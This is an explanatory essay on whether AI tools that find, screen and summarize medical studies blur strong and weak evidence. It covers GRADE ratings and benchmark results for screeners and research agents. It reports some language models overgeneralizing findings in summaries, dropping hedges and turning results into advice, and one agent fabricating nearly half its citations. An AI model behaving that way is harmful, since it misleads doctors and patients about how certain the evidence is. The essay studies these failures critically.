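# Will AI Evidence Synthesis Flatten the Distinction Between Strong and Weak Findings?

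## How medicine ranks evidence and what flattening would mean

Evidence synthesis means finding, appraising and combining the studies that bear on a question. Its standard product in medicine is the systematic review, whose authors set out in advance how they will search for studies, which ones they will include and how they will appraise the quality of each. They also state how far readers can trust each result. Panels that write clinical guidelines build on those statements, so a finding ought to reach doctors and patients labelled somewhere between "well established" and "nobody really knows".

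Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to read and write it, now do parts of this work. Researchers use them to find, screen and summarize studies and to judge their quality, and some doctors and patients ask a chatbot instead of reading a review. A model could get every number right and still drop the labels, describing a shaky finding in the same tone as a solid one. Flattening means losing the difference in how strongly a text presents well-supported and poorly supported findings. Whether that loss matters depends on whether medicine's way of telling strong evidence from weak works.

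### Why some studies deserve more weight

The philosopher John Worrall (2002), in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, gives the example of a large group of people with colds who take vitamin C and all recover within a week. This result proves little, because colds clear up by themselves. Nobody can tell what the vitamin did without a control group of people who took something else or nothing. Even a control group helps little if the vitamin takers were healthier to begin with. Researchers can match the two groups on age, smoking and anything else they know to matter, but not on factors that nobody has thought of.

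A randomized controlled trial (RCT) assigns people to treatments by chance rather than by a doctor's choice. A doctor who believes in a new drug may, without noticing, steer the patients most likely to benefit towards it and leave the frail ones in the control group. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto, whom Worrall quotes, thought that such selection could not plausibly produce a spurious tenfold difference in outcomes but could easily produce a twofold one. Many real treatments have effects that are less than twofold.

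Larger trials are also less likely to mistake luck for a treatment effect. If half of all patients recover from an illness anyway and a treatment does nothing, the recovery rates of treated and untreated groups of ten patients each will still differ by 20 percentage points or more about half the time. With a thousand patients in each group, a gap that large almost never occurs. A series of a dozen treated patients with no control group is therefore weak in two ways, because it is small and has no comparison group. A large randomized trial fixes both problems.

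Reasoning like this led to evidence hierarchies, which rank study designs by how much their results can be trusted. A typical hierarchy puts systematic reviews of randomized trials at the top and single randomized trials just below. The next levels are cohort studies, which follow people who did and did not get a treatment, and case-control studies, which start with people who did and did not fall ill and look back at what they took. Case series and expert opinion are at the bottom.

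### The steps of a systematic review

A guide from the University of Auckland divides the process into seven steps, in this order:

1. Reviewers frame a question and decide which studies will count as answers to it.
2. They search for studies.
3. They select the studies that meet their criteria.
4. They extract the data from each one.
5. They assess each study for risk of bias, meaning how likely it is that flaws in its design or conduct have distorted its result.
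6. They synthesize the findings, often by meta-analysis, a weighted average of the studies' results.
7. They write up the review.

Before the search begins, the reviewers write a protocol for the whole review. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), a chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, the international network that did most to develop the method, explains that reviewers who already know the results may change the question or the inclusion rules to fit them. Cochrane also does not accept reviews by a single author. At least two people select studies, extract data and rate certainty independently, so that they can catch each other's mistakes. A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, according to the handbook's *Introduction* (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024). Saving that time is much of the appeal of automating reviews.

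Reviewers explicitly judge the strength of evidence in the fifth and sixth steps, but problems in the earlier steps can distort those judgements. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Someone who searched only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently favourable, and would have had good reason to call the evidence strong.

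### How GRADE rates certainty

The standard system for turning all this into a label is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organizations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization. In 2025 its developers restated the essentials as Core GRADE because twenty years of papers had left the guidance badly organized and partly out of date (Guyatt, 2025, *Why Core GRADE is needed*).

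For the authors of a review, certainty of evidence means how sure one can be that an estimated effect is close to the true one. It has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, set out the procedure for Cochrane reviews. Raters start randomized evidence at high. They start observational evidence at low, because the people who got a treatment may differ from those who did not in ways that no statistical adjustment removes. (Raters who use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for judging bias in non-randomized studies, may start at high, but they should then normally take off two levels for the lack of randomization, which comes to the same thing.)

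Five things can lower the rating. The first is risk of bias in the studies. Cochrane's example of a severe case, which lowers the rating by two levels, is surgery for a slipped disc. The only trial of long-term benefit had poorly concealed allocation of patients, and the surgeon scored the results knowing who had had the operation. The second is inconsistency, when results differ widely between studies and nobody can explain why. The third is indirectness, when the studies addressed a somewhat different question, for instance by testing a heart drug only in people with diabetes, or by measuring a laboratory value instead of illness. The fourth is imprecision, when there are too few patients or events to narrow the range of plausible effects. The fifth is publication bias, the suspicion that unfavourable studies are missing. Fourteen small trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids showed large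 benefits in only 1,432 patients altogether, and manufacturers were heavily involved in most of them, which should make a rater suspect publication bias.

Each problem usually costs one level, or two if it is very serious, and nothing can fall below very low.

Three things can raise a rating, almost always for observational evidence:

- A large effect. If a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, raters may go up one level, and if it changes the risk fivefold they may go up two. Observational studies linked sleeping face down with about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which Guyatt and colleagues consider worth one level.
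- A dose-response gradient. The painkiller rofecoxib went with a 33% higher risk of heart and circulatory events at low doses and a 119% higher risk at high doses.
- Biases that all point the wrong way. Death rates were higher in for-profit hospitals even though their patients were probably less sick, so the true gap is if anything wider than the data show.

Core GRADE keeps only the large effect and the dose-response gradient, and it warns about the gradient. Studies once found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to have pancreatic cancer, but heavy smokers drank more coffee, and smoking was the cause.

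Case series, which have no control group, are nearly always rated as very low-certainty evidence. But the lack of a control group matters only when it leaves another explanation open. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found that the procedure perforated the bowel in 0.85 of every 1,000. Bowels hardly ever perforate by themselves within a given month, so a comparison group would have added nothing, and Guyatt and colleagues count this as high-certainty evidence of harm.

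Each rating covers all the relevant studies of one outcome, taken together, so the same set of trials can receive different ratings for different outcomes. In Cochrane's model table on compression stockings for long flights, the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots is high certainty. The evidence is moderate certainty for clots in surface veins, and it is low certainty for swollen legs because the trials measured swelling without blinding and on an unvalidated scale. A guideline panel that wants one overall rating usually takes the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*.

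Certainty is also separate from the strength of a recommendation. *An overview of the GRADE approach and a peek at the future* describes how a panel weighs certainty alongside the size of the benefits and harms, what patients value, and cost when deciding how firmly to recommend a treatment. A panel could be quite certain that a drug shortens a cold by three hours and still decline to recommend it. Treating "strongly recommended" as "strongly proven", or the reverse, confuses the two ratings.

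### Grading one outcome

An invented case shows the procedure at work. Six randomized trials with 2,000 participants compare a daily tablet with a placebo in people over 75 who live at home. The outcome is at least one fall within a year. In the placebo group 300 people in 1,000 fall, and in the tablet group 255, a risk ratio of 0.85. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.74 to 0.98. In absolute terms the tablet prevents 45 falls per 1,000 people, with a plausible range of 6 to 78. ("Falls" here is short for people who fall at least once.)

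The trials are randomized, so the rating starts at high.

Four of the six studies lost a quarter of their participants before the year ended, and those four have 70% of the weight in the average. Core GRADE suggests that studies at high risk of bias dominate once they have more than about 55% to 65% of the weight. The raters then consider the direction of the bias. More people dropped out of the tablet group, and the dropouts were frailer, so the bias probably makes the tablet look better than it is. The raters lower the rating one level, to moderate.

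The six trials' risk ratios lie between 0.78 and 0.93 and their intervals overlap, so any inconsistency is negligible. The participants belong to the population under review and the outcome is the one they care about, so the evidence is direct. Every finished trial in the trial registries has published results.

The remaining question is imprecision, and the answer depends on the claim being rated. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing that claim, the target of the rating, as a separate step. If the claim is that the tablet prevents some falls, the evidence is precise enough, because the interval excludes no effect and the trials recorded 555 falls, above the 400 events that the Cochrane handbook mentions as a rule of thumb. The final rating is then moderate. But suppose the reviewers decided beforehand that preventing fewer than 20 falls per 1,000 would not be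 worth a daily tablet. The interval includes effects as small as 6 fewer falls per 1,000, so the rating for the claim that the tablet prevents a worthwhile number of falls drops again, to low, and nothing justifies raising it.

The same six trials therefore support both "the tablet probably prevents some falls" and "the tablet may prevent enough falls to matter". A summary that reads "the tablet substantially reduces falls" claims more than either statement, even if all its figures are correct. If the same numbers had come from cohort studies with the same dropout problem, the rating would have started at low and ended at very low.

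### The case against the pyramid

Philosophers have attacked evidence hierarchies for decades, and some of what they say is right.

Worrall challenges the place of randomized trials at the top of the ranking. Defenders of randomization often say that it balances the groups on every factor, known and unknown, which is literally false because a single random draw can be lopsided. Even if each factor is unlikely to be unbalanced, there are indefinitely many factors, so the chance that at least one is unbalanced may be high. The statistician Stephen Senn (2012) makes the stronger argument in *Randomization, ratios and rationality*. He replies that a trial has only one variable of interest, the outcome. An imbalance matters only as far as it shifts the outcome, and the margin of error around a trial's result already allows for the chance shifts that all the hidden factors produce together.

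His reply does not refute Worrall's larger conclusion. Worrall accepts one argument for randomization as conclusive, which is that it stops doctors from choosing which treatment each patient gets. But he says randomization is inessential if researchers can rule out selection bias another way, and that careful non-randomized studies deserve more credit than they get. He cites two comparisons from 2000 in which well-designed observational studies did not systematically exaggerate effects relative to randomized trials on the same questions, whereas older comparisons had found that they did.

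His main case is ECMO, a technique for oxygenating blood outside the body. In the 1970s more than 80% of newborns with a certain lung condition died. A team in Michigan began treating them with ECMO, and over several years fewer than 20% of the babies they treated died. Expecting colleagues to dismiss a comparison with past patients, the team ran a randomized trial in which the odds of assignment shifted towards whichever treatment was succeeding. All eleven babies who got ECMO lived, and the one who got the conventional treatment died. Some commentators then asked for further randomized trials.

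Raters using GRADE could defend quite different answers in this case. A fall in mortality from 80% to 20% is a fourfold change, large enough to raise a rating. But comparisons with past patients are almost always at high risk of bias, which normally rules out an upgrade under Core GRADE. Core GRADE does, however, allow for conditions in which patients almost always did badly until a new treatment became available.

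The philosopher Nancy Cartwright makes another objection, which *Down with the Hierarchies* (Stegenga, 2013) reports and extends. A randomized trial can show that a treatment works in the trial, but showing that it will work for other patients may need different evidence, because the people and the circumstances differ. Stegenga adds that most serious harms of drugs come to light after approval, through observational reports that hierarchies place near the bottom.

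Stegenga mainly argues that readers can learn little about actual studies from a ranking of ideal designs. He describes RECORD, a randomized trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone that its manufacturer set up after smaller trials had suggested that the drug harmed the heart. The investigators counted all cardiovascular hospitalizations and deaths together, which made any harm from the drug harder to detect. They also enrolled unusually healthy people, whose heart attack rate was about 40% of that of comparable patients outside the trial. Sloppiness is not rare in randomized trials, and in one set of 107 trials of a single treatment, 85% did not make clear whether the researchers had concealed the allocation. The early evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, on the other hand, came from large observational studies.

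The usual reply is that GRADE rates a body of evidence, not just the study design. It can rate randomized evidence with serious flaws as very low and observational evidence as high. *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies* (Jerkert, 2021) considers what "stronger" might mean in a hierarchy. It finds that GRADE is consistent with randomized evidence being typically stronger, but not with every randomized trial being stronger than every observational study, since upgrading and downgrading can reverse the order.

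Stegenga anticipates this reply and finds it inadequate. He says that design still sets the starting rating, and that every other feature can move it only a level or two, however much that feature matters. He adds that raters who weigh many features have abandoned the hierarchy and should say so. He prefers quality assessment tools, which are checklists that score a study on up to 35 features. But in separate work on those tools, he reports that different raters using the same tool often disagree, and that different tools often give conflicting assessments of the same study.

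He is right that part of the pyramid survives. An excellent cohort study that finds a 30% reduction in risk, with no dose-response gradient, will normally keep its low rating because the effect is too small to justify an upgrade. Defenders of this rule can answer that Doll and Peto thought bias could produce the whole of an effect this size. The rule seems reasonable, but only as a default. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a 2025 letter to the BMJ, makes the opposite complaint, that people use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed trials.

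An AI system should therefore preserve justified differences in certainty rather than a fixed pyramid that puts every randomized trial above every cohort study. A difference is justified if someone can identify what makes one finding more doubtful than another, such as the lost participants in the falls trials or the unblinded surgeon. Worrall's approach is closer to GRADE than their dispute suggests, since both involve asking which other explanations of a result the evidence has ruled out.

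### Measuring flattening

A simple yardstick makes it easier to compare tests that report their results in different ways. The one below is a home-made device and no established statistic. Score the certainty of each finding in the source from 1 (very low) to 4 (high). Score the strength with which the output presents it on the same scale: 4 for a flat statement that a treatment works, 3 for "probably", 2 for "may", 1 for an admission that the evidence leaves the question open. (Cochrane's own tables use "probably" for moderate and "may" for low certainty.) Then take the slope of output on source, which is how many levels the output rises, on average, for each level the source rises:

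slope = Σ(source − mean source)(output − mean output) ÷ Σ(source − mean source)²

An AI summary might present four findings with source scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 as 4, 4, 3 and 3. The source scores differ from their mean by 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the output scores differ from theirs by 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The products of the paired differences add up to 2 and the squared source differences add up to 5, so the slope is 2/5, or 0.4. The slope would be 1 for a faithful summary and 0 for one that gave every finding the same strength.

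The slope alone does not tell what went wrong, as these versions of the same four findings show:

| What the output does | Output scores | Slope | Average output (source: 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports faithfully | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Raises each finding one level, with a ceiling of 4 | 4, 4, 3, 2 | 0.7 | 3.25 |
| Raises the weakest finding by two levels | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Compresses towards the middle | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
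| Misranks | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

Inflation means presenting a finding as stronger or broader than its source supports. It can flatten the distinction between strong and weak findings even without any tendency to treat them alike. If a synthesis raises findings by one level, those already at the top level can't rise, so the gap between them and the others shrinks. If no finding starts at the top, the gaps stay the same. For example, findings at levels 3, 2 and 1 that are presented as 4, 3 and 2 are all inflated, but the slope of presented strength against actual strength is still 1.

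Compression pulls findings towards a middle category. A cautious writer who puts "may" or "probably" in front of every finding compresses them, which understates the strong findings as much as it overstates the weak ones. Random misranking uses the whole scale but assigns levels partly at random. If the levels were assigned entirely at random, the slope over many findings would be close to 0.

The three faults cause different harms. A reader who knows that a source always inflates by one level can mark most of its claims down by one. Compression loses information, because readers can't tell which of two findings is stronger if both are reported as "may". Misranking is worst for the individual reader, because the ranking looks careful and nothing hints that it is wrong.

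The slope is a crude measure because it treats the step from very low to low as equal to the step from moderate to high, and these steps may not be equal. Jerkert points out that GRADE's levels simplify a continuous scale, and that researchers have not agreed on any measure of evidential strength with equal intervals. The slope is also only as accurate as the source scores, which come from human raters who make mistakes. It can exceed 1 when a writer exaggerates a modest difference. Measuring it requires findings of more than one strength, because a test that uses only weak studies can reveal inflation but not flattening.

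## How AI finds and selects studies

AI systems pick studies in two main ways, and one of them has a much better record than the other.

In the first approach, people run the search and an LLM screens the results. A librarian or reviewer collects keywords and synonyms, has a colleague check them, then rewrites the search for each database and runs it. *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools* (Wills, 2026) describes each of these steps. The search returns hundreds or thousands of records, most of them irrelevant. The LLM reads each title and abstract, compares it with written inclusion criteria and marks the record "include" or "exclude". Because every record gets a decision, anyone can count the mistakes later.

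The second way is to have the AI do the search too. A research agent is an LLM that writes its own queries, reads the top results, searches again and then writes a report with references. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer one as a "research" or "deep research" mode. The agent stops once it has enough material for an answer, sometimes after a handful of papers, and the user rarely sees a full list of what it passed over.

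### Why a relevant study may not be eligible

Most AI search tools rank papers by topic. They convert the question and each paper into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then return the papers whose numbers are closest to the question's. A randomized trial and a case series of the same drug for the same illness get similar numbers because they share most of their vocabulary, and the words that distinguish them may fill only half a line of the abstract.

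*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 422 published meta-analyses. One review was limited to trials of time-restricted eating combined with exercise, in which the control group did the same exercise. The top 20 results from a search program trained for this kind of task included trial protocols, other reviews and trials with different exercise conditions, which were all on topic but did not meet the review's criteria. Another review, on salt intake, was limited to observational studies, randomized trials and studies that use inherited gene variants as a natural experiment. The program's first 100 results included fewer than 30% of that review's studies.

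A topic search picks up almost nothing about a study's design or comparator, which are much of what GRADE uses to judge the strength of evidence. The search tool Consensus also graphs how the papers it finds answer a question. A critic at McGill University who looked up ear seeds and craniosacral therapy complained that the graphs rested on a few papers, that it was unclear how they were chosen, and that the quality of each study did not seem to count. If every paper counts equally, the distinction between strong and weak evidence is lost before anyone writes a summary.

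Written criteria can prevent this, provided that something checks every record against every rule.

### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, of which 40 are eligible. A model screens them with a sensitivity of 0.95 (it keeps 95% of the eligible studies) and a specificity of 0.95 (it rejects 95% of the others).

- Of the 40 eligible studies it keeps 0.95 × 40 = 38 and loses 2.
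- Of the 4,960 ineligible records it rejects 4,712 and keeps 248.

A reviewer now has 286 records to read instead of 5,000, or 94% fewer, but only 13% of them belong in the review. If nobody removes the 248 false inclusions, they will outnumber the eligible studies by more than six to one. Many will be the near misses described above, which study the right drug but make the wrong comparison.

Because eligible studies are rare, AI screening produces many false inclusions, and testing on a balanced sample hides this. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* reported results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models on 23 Cochrane reviews. On 800 selected abstracts, up to 93% of a model's inclusions were correct. On 119,695 records from realistic searches, only 0.4% to 10% of inclusions were correct, even with the best combinations of model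 and prompt.

Missing two of 40 trials may matter a great deal or not at all, depending on which two are missed. If all 40 are about the same size and chance picks the two, the confidence interval widens by less than 3%, which no reader would notice. But suppose the 38 trials that remain are small and together show a risk ratio of 0.80, while the missing two are large, found no effect and would have carried half the weight. The full set gives a risk ratio of about 0.89, so the review reports a 20% reduction in risk when it should report 11%. The review also gets the certainty wrong, because raters who can't see the large trials don't know that only the small ones found a benefit, which would be a reason to suspect inconsistency or publication bias. The missing two could also be the only trials that ran long enough to record a harm.

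Sensitivity counts all of these losses as the same 5%.

### Screening compared with human reviewers

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) presented otto-SR, the best-known screening system. According to its project page, otto-SR used GPT-4.1 to screen studies and o3-mini-high to extract data. On 32,357 records from five reviews, its screening had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level researchers using the traditional method of two people per record.

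The team then redid an entire issue of Cochrane reviews, 12 reviews with 146,276 records, in two days. They equated this with 12 work-years. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out that this estimate assumes a year per review. otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review and found a median of 2 eligible studies that the original authors had probably missed. Statistical significance appeared in two of the 12 reviews and disappeared in one.

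Those three changes affect the strength of the evidence as well as its direction. Raters have a reason to lower the certainty when a confidence interval includes "no effect", so their rating can change if the interval starts or stops including it. A more complete search can therefore make the difference between strong and weak findings clearer.

The median of 0 lost studies per review is little guide to the worst cases. The quartiles are 0 and 0.25, which, if calculated in the usual way, mean that otto-SR lost at least one study in three of the twelve reviews. A later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a total of 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra 50 may have been published after the original searches, since the team was updating the reviews as well as repeating them. This version also specifies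 that two people reviewed every discrepancy, so the changed results came from both the software and its human checkers.

There is also some doubt about the human baseline. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, tested Elicit, a commercial research assistant, on abstracts from 108 Cochrane reviews and found a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 92.5%. (Half of the eight authors work for Elicit and the other half for Pfizer.) For comparison, Elicit in May 2026 credited pairs of human reviewers with 98% and 69% on abstracts. These are very different people from the ones in the otto-SR test, as the example of 5,000 records with 40 eligible studies makes plain:

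| Screener | Eligible studies found | Eligible studies lost | False inclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 38.7 | 1.3 | 104 |
| Human pairs, as measured by Cao and colleagues | 32.7 | 7.3 | 94 |
| Elicit, as measured by Tang and colleagues | 38.8 | 1.2 | 372 |
| Human pairs, as cited by Elicit | 39.2 | 0.8 | 1,538 |

Much of the gap probably comes from the stage at which each team measured accuracy. Human reviewers screening abstracts usually keep any doubtful study and exclude it later, after reading the full text, so their abstract screening has high sensitivity and poor specificity. Cao and colleagues scored everyone against the final decisions. The claim in the first version of the preprint that otto-SR is "superhuman" therefore depends on which humans it is compared with. Still, *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* (2025) found that the published meta-analyses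 it checked had missed at least 10% of the studies they should have included.

Cochrane reviews are also among the easiest to screen for, because their questions are unusually precise. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Flash and several smaller models on two psychiatric reviews from outside Cochrane. In the smaller review, several models did well at finding the eligible studies but also included many ineligible ones. In the larger one, on early symptoms before psychosis, most models rejected irrelevant records efficiently but missed many of the 71 studies that the human reviewers had included. The models' confidence scores did not track how often their decisions were right, so a reviewer could not rely on rechecking only the low-confidence decisions.

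Some of these losses occur because the models apply the criteria too strictly. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery*, a March 2025 study, found that models were more likely to exclude a study when the criteria were more complex. For example, a model that applies an age criterion strictly would exclude a study whose abstract doesn't mention the patients' ages. When the researchers told the models to tolerate small mismatches, average sensitivity rose to 98%.

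AI can rank most eligible studies near the top of a list and still place a few far down. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) had GPT-5 Thinking rank 144,120 abstracts from 25 Cochrane searches by how likely each was to be eligible. The top 15% contained 79% of the main trial reports, but a reader would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to find them all. The team could not explain why some eligible studies ranked so low.

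### How much research agents find

Agents do far worse than screeners, and *MetaSyn* comes closest to explaining why, because it scores the search and the final selection separately. Each system received a research question and its eligibility criteria, searched a collection of 140,585 articles, and wrote a report listing the studies it included. For 86 questions, Xie and colleagues then compared that list with the studies included in the published meta-analysis.

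The search worked better than the selection. The specially trained search program put 91.7% of the right articles into its top 200. LLMs then read those 200 abstracts in one go and wrote the report. The best of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, included 51.2% of the right articles, and GPT-5.4 included 48.4%. Two agents that used GPT-5.4 to run their own repeated searches listed only about five articles per report. About three quarters of those were correct, but they made up only 27% to 30% of the right articles.

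GPT-5.4 listed only 48.0% of the right articles even when Xie and colleagues gave it nothing else, so the 180 or so wrong articles in the pile do not seem to explain its omissions. When the right articles were put at the top of the pile, mechanically taking the first 12 recovered 74.4% of them, compared with 48.6% for the model given the same pile. The model may have been choosing a sample of good examples when the task called for all of them, or applying the criteria too strictly to short abstracts. Screening each abstract explicitly did not help, since a system that did so kept only 49% of the eligible articles it had retrieved.

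*MetaSyn* is a somewhat harsh test. It gives credit only for articles that appear in the report, so an article that the model used without naming it counts as missed. But a reader can check only the studies that a report names. *MetaSyn* also treats the published lists as correct, and some eligibility decisions need the full text.

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested whether seven AI agents could find the 19 laboratory papers that experts had chosen for a 2006 table on how strongly calcium binds to cardiac troponin, a heart muscle protein. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finding 53.7% of them on average, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.9% and the specialized literature agent Edison with 29.5%. Five of the seven agents invented no references, but Qwen3.7-Plus made up 45% of its citations. Each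 agent could list at most 20 papers, and some of those it listed in place of the experts' choices may have been sound.

Elicit's test results have improved a lot, though this may not mean the tool itself has. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) tested Elicit's review mode in February and March 2025 on four questions that earlier reviews had answered. Average sensitivity was 39.5%, against 94.5% for the original searches. The comparison favours the original searches, because the list of eligible studies consisted of the studies the original reviews had included plus the 11 that only Elicit found. Elicit also let through nine studies from before 2015 despite an explicit date limit, and it gave two copies of the same article different scores, one above the cut-off and one below.

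By November 2026, Tang and colleagues had reported that Elicit's search found 95% of the included studies, averaged over 888 Cochrane reviews. Lau and Golder counted only studies that made it through both search and screening, so their figure is not directly comparable. In their data on the search alone, 115 of 206 eligible studies (56%) appeared in Elicit's first 500 results. This is a fairer comparison with the 95%, although Tang and colleagues counted only studies with a digital object identifier, the standard code for online articles, which older and more obscure reports often lack. The share of studies found also depends on how many results one reads. In an August 2026 comparison on a set of biomedical questions, Elicit found 60.3% of the known relevant papers within its first 50 results, and the next-best web search tool found 40.3%.

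### Which studies go missing

Some of the omissions are close to random. In the troponin test, Opus 4.8 found between 37% and 74% of the papers depending on the run, so two people who asked the same question could have received quite different evidence. Pooling results helps reduce such omissions. No single system in *MetaSyn* listed much more than half of the right articles, but all twelve configurations together listed 75.7%.

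Access explains a good part of the pattern in the remaining losses. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on a topic whose literature was completely known, the 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. On the open web, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42 of them, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 found 15. With the same prompt and a university library login, they found 82 and 79. Without uniform access, five tools together found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward and 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Many older articles in one journal exist online only as scanned images, so no search can match a phrase inside them.

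The tools missed important articles too. Only 18 of the 102 articles discussed the Spanish plume in any depth, and each tool found between 4 and 12 of those. The researchers then gave three tools all 102 articles. These tools correctly classified all 18 as substantial, but they also classified as substantial between 40% and 79% of the articles that mentioned the plume only in passing.

Lau and Golder blame Elicit's search itself for the studies it failed to find. On average, 81% of those studies were in the database it searched, and 65% of the ones in the database were free to read. These data suggest that subscriptions are only part of the explanation, although *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) attributes Lau and Golder's 39.5% figure to reliance on open-access papers.

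In their larger review, Godhwani and Benrimoh found that the models missed 55% of the closed-access studies and 12% of the open-access ones, even though every model could read the abstracts without a paywall. Perhaps the models recognize papers whose full text was in their training data and are more likely to include them. Fame may have a similar effect, since *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the references models produce lean heavily towards free and much-cited papers.

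Access and age are weak indicators of a study's quality. A paywalled trial can be excellent, and omitting it may make a review less precise without biasing the result. Study design matters more directly, and the evidence on screening is fairly reassuring. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026), Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in all five reviews tested. Two of those reviews covered observational data analysed as though they came from a trial.

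The problem is harder when a tool's chance of missing a study depends on the study's results. Lau and Golder left the question of whether Elicit favours certain types of study to later research. In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* (2026), Cochrane's editor-in-chief warns that most tools are commercial black boxes, so nobody can check whether one finds more trials that favour a particular drug company. Researchers could test for this from the outside by comparing the effect sizes and risk-of-bias ratings of the trials a tool finds with those of the trials it misses.

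Even an impartial tool will inherit the bias of the literature it searches. An agent that searched only journals, and not the trial registries, would miss the unpublished antidepressant trials just as a person would.

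## How AI summarizes a single study

Once a tool has found the right study it has to summarize it, and the words that mark a finding as weak are easy to drop. Here is an invented abstract:

> We randomly assigned 48 people over 60 at one sleep clinic to take a warm footbath before bed or keep their usual routine. Over two weeks, the footbath group reported falling asleep 9 minutes sooner (95% confidence interval 1 to 17 minutes). Warm footbaths may help older people fall asleep.

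A rater using GRADE would probably call this low-certainty evidence. The trial is tiny, and the participants timed themselves knowing which group they were in. The authors' "may" is therefore about right. A summary of this abstract can gain strength in several ways:

- A result in a sample becomes a general truth. "The footbath group fell asleep sooner" turns into "people who take footbaths fall asleep sooner". The past tense tied the result to 48 people at one clinic, and the present tense applies it to everybody.
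- A hedge disappears, so that "may help" turns into "help".
- A finding becomes advice, such as "older people who sleep badly should try a warm footbath".

None of these changes alters a number, but on the yardstick from the first section, "warm footbaths help older people fall asleep" scores 4, while the evidence scores 2. Suppose another team measures sleep with monitors in 5,000 people at 40 clinics and finds the same 9 minutes, with a very narrow confidence interval. The same sentence would be a fair summary of that trial. Someone who reads only the two summaries can't tell which trial to rely on.

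### Broader claims than the source makes

Models make these changes often. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Four of the models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, were widely used in January 2024. The other six, tested in March 2025, included ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original texts were 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 100 abstracts from leading multidisciplinary science journals, and 100 full medical articles.

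Two researchers coded the conclusions of every original and every summary. They called a text "generalized" if it contained a result in the present tense, a recommendation, or a generic. A generic is a claim about a whole category without "some" or "most", such as "statins prevent heart attacks". All other texts counted as "restricted". A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.79 and 0.95). The coding measures how broad a claim is and largely ignores how certain it sounds, so many of the generalized claims contained "may" or "suggests".

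In one of the trials, the diabetes drug dulaglutide, taken weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described dulaglutide as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients and omitted the dose, the placebo comparison and the duration.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had generalized conclusions. When the researchers asked only for a summary, the number rose to 89 with LLaMA 3.3, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 46 with DeepSeek. The study's headline figure, that these three models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, is the increase over the original 20. The low end comes from DeepSeek's rise to 46, and the high end from LLaMA's rise to 93 when the researchers asked it to be accurate.

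Claude did much better. The count was 19 with Claude 2, 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of these differed significantly from the 20 in the originals, though 40 is twice as many. Apart from Claude and ChatGPT-4.5, newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, and so train models to write less cautiously. This may be right, but it doesn't explain why Claude's results were so different, since its training also uses human ratings.

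Because people exaggerate too, the researchers also compared three of the models with NEJM Journal Watch, a digest in which experts summarize new studies for doctors. For the same 100 full articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio makes a difference look larger than a comparison of percentages does. LLaMA's rise from 20 to 89 abstracts is a bit more than a fourfold increase, but the study's odds ratio for that model is 39.

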